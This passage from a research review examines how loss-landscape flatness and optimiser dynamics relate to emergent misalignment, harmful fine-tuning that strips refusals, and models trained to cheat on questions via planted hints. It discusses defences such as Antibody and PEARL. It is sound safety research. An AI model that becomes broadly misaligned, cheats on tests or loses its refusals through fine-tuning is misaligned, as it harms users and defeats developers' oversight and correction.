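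If the toy model starts at the narrow solution and trains without a penalty, it stays there because the loss is already zero. The Qwen models, however, moved away from the narrow solution. Either the medical loss still sloped downwards there, or noise in the gradients carried the parameters off. If there was a slope, the narrow solution was not a minimum of the medical loss, so it would be wrong to call it a sharp minimum.

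Flatness also depends on which loss we measure. If a small change to a model greatly alters its predictions on pretraining text, the pretraining loss usually curves steeply in that direction. The general solution's greater effect on these predictions therefore suggests that it lies in a sharp direction of the original model's loss. Nadaf found something similar in the original Qwen model, using eight weight directions derived from three misaligned versions of it. Total curvature along these directions was 6.9 times that along matched random ones, and none of them was flat. This is compatible with the noise test, which measures the fine-tuning loss around the end point of training. But it rules out the explanation that fine-tuning drifts into broad misalignment because the original model's loss is flat in that direction.

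### Why gradient flow might already choose the broad solution

Implicit regularisation may not be needed to explain the preference for the general solution, because that solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one in the comparison by Soligo and colleagues. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, also reduces the loss, so it might reach the general solution too.

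It is less clear why a model that misbehaves everywhere should predict bad medical advice better than one that misbehaves only in medicine. One suggestion is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and cross-entropy penalises even occasional mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 98% of the examples and 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.24. A broad model that always gives a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.16, although its average probability is lower. But language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear why they would make such mistakes, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

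Efficiency is a second reason why gradient flow would find the broad solution. Fine-tuning starts with no change to the model's weights, so a solution that needs only a small change is close to the starting point. In the two-parameter model, this was enough to produce mostly broad misbehaviour, even though the solutions had the same loss.

Some evidence also comes from the start of training. Nadaf calculated the direction of Adam's first step on the insecure code and on the same code with an educational framing. The step on the code without the framing did more to raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The direction of a first step does not depend on its size, so finite steps cannot have caused this difference. But the difference was only about 7% of an effect common to both versions, and a first step on harmless conversations pointed towards misaligned answers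 even more strongly. The measurement shows that the training data influence the direction immediately, but not that this influence determines where training ends.

### Changing the learning schedule

If step size determines whether training reaches the broad solution, changing the learning rate should change how broadly a model misbehaves, even at the same training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules to try to reach a different local minimum. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

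They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This was 16 points out of 100 on the 24 questions from the original work, 1.5 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, and 4.1 points on 200 everyday questions. The largest of many noisy differences will be above zero even if all the runs are equally aligned, and it should shrink as the number of questions grows, so these figures give little sign of a solution with both lower loss and better alignment. Training loss predicted alignment much better than the schedule did. On the 320 questions, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84, meaning that runs with lower loss tended to be less aligned.

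Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all broadly misaligned. The test also used only one model and one dataset, and the example runs have learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, only a factor of three apart. The cyclic schedules gave very similar loss curves at the same learning rate. They left measuring sharpness to future work. The result is slight evidence against a strong effect of step size, but it cannot rule one out over a wider range.

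A larger change in the learning rate did make a difference in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned it on insecure code at 0.03 times the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. With the same number of steps, a lower rate also means much less training, so either the smaller steps or the reduced training could explain the result. In the open models trained on code, stopping early had a similar effect. On average, those that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Separating step size from the amount of training would have required about 33 times as many steps in the low-rate run.

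The late onset resembles the slow drift along a manifold of minima that gradient noise can cause after a model has fitted its data. Ordinary descent could also be responsible, because a high score on the coding task does not mean that the training loss has stopped falling. With medical data, misalignment appeared much earlier, after about 39% of the task, and stopping early enough to avoid it would have lost more than a tenth of the task performance.

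### Sensitivity to the data

Rao, Gong and colleagues question how robust emergent misalignment is in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, which reproduced the effect. They then trained it on safe advice, and about 40 examples were enough to realign it. When they trained it on risky advice again, it stayed aligned.

The realigned model's apparent resistance to misalignment came from a superficial difference between the datasets, so it does not show that the aligned solution is the stable one. Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

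Their finding about length concerns realignment and repeated misalignment, not the original appearance of the effect. It also doesn't directly undermine the test in which Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty, because they used the same medical data throughout. They also made their examples from other domains as similar in structure to the medical ones as possible. But the finding is a reason for caution about any claim of stability based on how a model responds to new training data, because that response can depend on features of the data unrelated to alignment.

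Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found such turns, but not consistently when behaviour changed. These results are not enough to support an account of emergent misalignment as a jump from one basin to another.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of finite steps

The evidence supports only the claim that, in the models tested, the broad solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller change to the weights and tolerates more noise. None of these studies was designed to test whether the optimiser's finite steps cause training to select that solution.

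The steering vector is a good place to start because it has only 5,120 parameters, so researchers could compute its full Hessian, which has about 26 million entries. With 6,000 training examples, they could also compute the exact gradient at every step, which removes minibatch noise. They would then train from the same starting point with plain gradient descent at learning rates spanning at least a factor of 100, using proportionally more steps at lower rates so that the slowest runs approximate gradient flow. At several fixed values of the training loss, they would compare how often each model misbehaves outside medicine, using the same judge and a large set of questions.

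If misbehaviour became broader at higher learning rates, a further run could test whether the modified loss explains it. It would use a small learning rate and add the penalty (h/4)‖∇E‖² explicitly, with h set to the higher rate. Repeating the experiment with minibatches would show what gradient noise adds.

| Result at equal training loss | Likely cause of the broad solution |
|---|---|
| Equally broad at every learning rate, including the smallest | Gradient flow |
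| Broader at higher learning rates, and the explicit penalty has the same effect | Implicit gradient regularisation |
| Broader only when the largest Hessian eigenvalue reaches 2/h | Oscillation at the edge of stability |
| Broader with minibatches than with full batches | Gradient noise |

The same methods would explain why a model reverts from the narrow solution to the broad one when the penalty is removed. If it reverts under full-batch training with very small steps, it is moving down a slope in the medical loss. If it reverts only with minibatches, noise is the more likely cause.

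A result for a steering vector and plain gradient descent might not hold for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes many layers and uses a version of Adam. To test this, researchers would need a measure of curvature that takes less compute than the full Hessian. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes one that needs fewer than ten evaluations of the loss, and applies it to models with 7 billion parameters. Researchers would also need to vary Adam's decay rates, since these can reverse its implicit bias.

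## Language-model experiments: does flatness make trained behaviour last?

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a language model for new tasks after its safety training, which can undo some of what it learned before. If small changes to the weights barely affect a trained behaviour, later fine-tuning should erode that behaviour less. Flatness could therefore matter for safety even if it had no influence on which behaviour the model learned.

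### How flatness could slow forgetting

In the model f(x) = abx, the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but further training changes that function at different speeds. Suppose new data require an output of zero at x = 1, and gradient descent continues with step size h = 0.001. The product ab then changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which at the start equals the sharpness of the old minimum. It halves in about 500 steps from the flat minimum (1, 1) and in about 7 from the sharp minimum (10, 0.1). The rescaling objection is therefore weaker against claims about persistence than against claims about generalisation.

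But flatness only delays the change. The new data contradict the old behaviour, so ab approaches zero from either starting point if training runs long enough. The size of the delay also depends on the optimiser. With Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, the change would take roughly 290 steps from the flatter minimum and 50 from the sharper one.

### Why local flatness may not be enough

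Watts and colleagues split their quadratic approximation for forgetting, which assumes that long pretraining has made the gradient negligible, into two factors:

forgetting ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the movement of the weights during fine-tuning, and κ is the curvature in that direction. The same formula applies to the loss on any trained behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, if the model is near a minimum of that loss.

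κ can be high even when the average curvature is low. Suppose a loss has 1,000 perpendicular directions, one with curvature 100 and the others with 0.01. A random shift of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.055 on average, but a shift of the same length along the steep direction raises it by 50. The fine-tuning data determine the direction of the shift, and developers usually don't know those data in advance.

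Low curvature at a minimum is also a poor guide to the loss at distant points. For example, the loss 0.005θ² + θ⁴ has a hundredth of the curvature of 0.5θ² at θ = 0. After a shift of 0.1, it rises by 0.00015, compared with 0.005 for the quadratic loss. But after a shift of 1, it rises by 1.005, compared with 0.5.

Despite these limits, flatter language models forgot less in the pretraining experiments of Watts and colleagues. SAM's advantage grew as they lengthened pretraining from 12 to 192 billion tokens. On three of their five fine-tuning datasets, models pretrained with AdamW became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, whereas SAM models kept improving. SAM also helped when they added elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights near their old values during fine-tuning. This is plausible if SAM lowers κ while elastic weight consolidation restricts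 Δ. They measured curvature and changed it in several ways, but the outcomes they tested were pretraining loss and benchmark scores, which measure capability, not safety.

### Flattening the loss on harmful examples

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If those data contain harmful examples, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, propose a defence that starts before the customer's data arrive. Their safety training keeps the loss on refusals low and adds a penalty:

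L_harm(θ) − the lowest value of L_harm within distance ρ of θ

L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, so it is high when the model is unlikely to give them. The penalty measures how much a small change in the weights could lower that loss. To first order, it equals ρ‖∇L_harm‖.

This is the flatness of a different loss from the one safety training minimises. The model should be on a high plateau of L_harm, where harmful answers are unlikely and small weight changes do not make them more likely. We have no reason to expect gradient descent's implicit bias to produce such a plateau, because that bias acts on the training loss.

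Cross-entropy makes the plateau hard to reach. If the model gives a harmful answer probability p, the loss on that answer is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the answer's raw score has size 1 − p. At p = 0.01 the slope is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so training on an answer the model almost never gives has a strong effect. When p is this small, the loss can be flat only if small changes to the weights hardly affect the raw score.

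In the main test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and counted its harmful answers to 699 malicious prompts. The full defence also gives less weight to training examples that the model is more likely to refuse than answer, and trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

| Defence | Harmful answers | Accuracy on mathematics |
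|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatness penalty | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Penalty and weighting of examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Full defence | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Across four kinds of customer data, an average of 7.0% of answers were harmful with the full defence, compared with 15.3% with the next best method and 33.6% without a defence. The full defence did worst on general instruction-following data, where 24.2% of answers were harmful.

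The second row of the table is good evidence that the penalty itself makes refusals last longer, because nothing else in the procedure changed. Nguyen and colleagues also confirmed that harmful examples had smaller gradients at the start of fine-tuning. They measured the slope of L_harm, not its curvature, so the result does not show that a low Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue protects refusals.

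The protection has limits, which is consistent with flatness being a local property. Booster, an earlier defence, uses the same penalty at a fixed strength, although its designers justified the penalty as a simulation of harmful fine-tuning. Models protected by Booster gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 9.1% after 1,000 and 44.5% after 2,500. The full Antibody defence lasted much longer but also began to fail at high learning rates.

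### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. Developers typically start from a model pretrained on internet images and text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of robot demonstrations. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the cream cheese, the robot may do so even when told to pick up the butter. The pretrained model could tell the two apart, so the failure is a form of forgetting.

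Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied SAM during this fine-tuning. They trained a model called π0.5 on 40 simulated tasks and tested it on three benchmarks with 138 tasks in total, which pair familiar scenes with instructions that the model had not seen there. They defined sharpness as

S = 100 × (largest rise in loss within distance ρ)/(1 + loss)

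and also estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue for the action head, the part of the network that produces movements. All the runs in the table used the same learning-rate schedule, with lower rates than the default.

| Fine-tuning method | S | Largest eigenvalue | Success, LIBERO-PRO | Success, LangGap | Success, LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | 0.032 | 9.04 | 29.7% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
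| Lower learning rate only | 0.022 | 9.04 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| Weight decay | 0.021 | 7.70 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| Weight averaging | 0.015 | 7.52 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| SAM | 0.010 | 3.91 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 3.98 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

Flatter models usually did better. Ranking the methods by S puts 12 of the 15 pairs in the correct order on LIBERO-PRO, 14 on LangGap and 12 on LIBERO-CF. But flatness is not the only thing that matters. With weight averaging, the model was flatter than with the lower learning rate alone, but it succeeded less often on two of the three benchmarks. Adding weight averaging to SAM made the model slightly sharper and improved all three scores.

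Zhang and Bisk also applied SAM to individual parts of the network. Applying it only to the action head made that part flatter, but success on LIBERO-PRO stayed around 37%, compared with 42.2% when they applied SAM to the whole network. On a real robot, SAM raised average success on five pick-and-place tasks from 13.8% to 36.3%.

The forgetting formula depends on the curvature of the pretraining loss before fine-tuning. These measurements describe the fine-tuning loss after fine-tuning, so they don't test the formula directly, since one loss can be flat while the other is sharp. Zhang and Bisk's plots of the model's internal representations of objects are more direct evidence that knowledge survived. Categories that ordinary fine-tuning had mixed together stayed in clearer clusters with SAM. The tests again measure capability, in this case whether the robot carries out an instruction, rather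 than whether it keeps to safety training.

### Preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer's own probability can still fall, because pushing down the rejected answer shifts probability towards whichever answer was already most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this side effect to curvature.

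The analysis uses a classifier with fixed features. Each update that lowers an answer's probability multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by about 1 + s(λ + rλ²), where s is the effective step size and r is the scaled size of SAM's displacement. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the error grows by 5% per step without SAM and by 3.75% with r = −0.5. The displacement must be negative to slow this growth because the update increases the rejected answer's loss. In practice, DPO already reverses the sign of that loss, so the usual form of SAM has the desired effect.

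Luo and colleagues displaced only the weights of the output layer, which added 2–3% to the training time. With Pythia-2.8B, a model judge preferred the trained model's dialogue answers to the human-preferred ones in 60.5% of cases, compared with 56.4% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 36.6% and 34.8%. Mistral-7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, and its Hessian trace fell by 11%, from 13,370 to 11,860. Luo and colleagues did not vary flatness separately from the method, so the lower trace may or may not have caused the improvement.

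One experiment tested safety by measuring how often Gemma-2B-IT refused harmful requests from SorryBench. The model refused 72.3% of test prompts before preference training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. Combining SAM with a method that filters the training data raised refusals from 78.5% to 87.7%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 65, so the test set probably had 65 prompts, and adding SAM to DPO would have produced three more refusals. The sharpness measurement came from a different model. The experiment measured refusals immediately after preference training, so it does not show whether they would persist after further fine-tuning.

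### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This improves the first attempt but can suppress rarer correct solutions. When both models get hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original model sometimes solves more problems than the trained one, so training can erode existing abilities.

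In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added SAM to three such algorithms, applying it only at regular intervals to save computation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on five other sets of problems. The table shows the average percentage solved within 256 attempts.

| Algorithm | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with SAM | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with SAM |
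|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.8% | 67.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| DAPO | 65.2% | 68.6% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| CISPO | 65.5% | 68.5% | 47.4% | 48.7% |

First-attempt accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. SAM did better in all six comparisons, but each is based on three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every pair. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar gain, from 59.4% to 61.4%.

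The difference was clearer in a test on programming problems. The original model solved 91.5% within 256 attempts. This fell to 85.6% after ordinary training with GRPO and to 89.6% with SAM. However, SAM lowered first-attempt accuracy from 56.7% to 54.5%. It therefore preserved more of the original range of solutions but lost some of the improvement that training was meant to produce.

Kim and colleagues also counted the maths problems that the original Qwen model could solve and the trained model could not. These made up 6.3% of the test problems after GRPO and 2.8% with SAM. The researchers measured flatness for only one pair of models, by adding random noise to the weights. The noise raised the training loss by an average of 0.443 for the GRPO model and 0.060 for the SAM model.

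Those models differed in more than flatness. On the steps that used SAM, Kim and colleagues also subtracted the mean from the gradients and adjusted the size of SAM's displacement to the difficulty of each problem. For comparison, they tested F-GRPO, which gives easy problems less weight but doesn't use SAM. It reached 50.3% on Llama, almost the same as GRPO with SAM, but only 65.2% on Qwen. These results concern capability, and a model that keeps a wider range of correct solutions does not necessarily keep its safety training.

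### Would bad behaviour last too?

The formula for forgetting is the same for good and bad behaviour, so if low curvature protects refusals from later fine-tuning, it should also protect a harmful habit from later safety training. A developer who made a model flatter before discovering a harmful habit could make that habit harder to remove.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest, though only indirectly, that a behaviour can withstand random changes to the weights and still give way quickly to training aimed at removing it. Soligo and colleagues found that broad misbehaviour tolerated more noise in the weights than narrow misbehaviour did, yet Rao and colleagues realigned a broadly misaligned model of the same size with only about 40 examples. The two studies used different training data, and Rao and colleagues did not test tolerance to noise.

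He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, study how well such corrections last. They trained some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, and fine-tuned others on insecure code to make them misbehave broadly. They then suppressed the misbehaviour with several methods and trained the models further, either on the original bad data or on unrelated reasoning problems.

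Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers reduced a 20-billion-parameter model's cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, but He and colleagues report that this kind of correction was often shallow and easy to reverse. Their method, PEARL, starts the model partway through a bad answer and uses reinforcement learning to reward it for recovering. PEARL reduced the rate to 2.0%, and its corrections lasted longer in most settings. However, supervised fine-tuning lasted longer when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received a large amount of further training on cheating.

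He and colleagues compare training methods, not degrees of flatness. They attribute PEARL's durability to the model practising recovery from a wider range of bad starts, which need not involve lower curvature. To test flatness itself, researchers could train the same misbehaviour with and without SAM, choose models that misbehave equally often, and give them identical corrective training. If flatness protects behaviour in general, the SAM models should need more examples to stop misbehaving.
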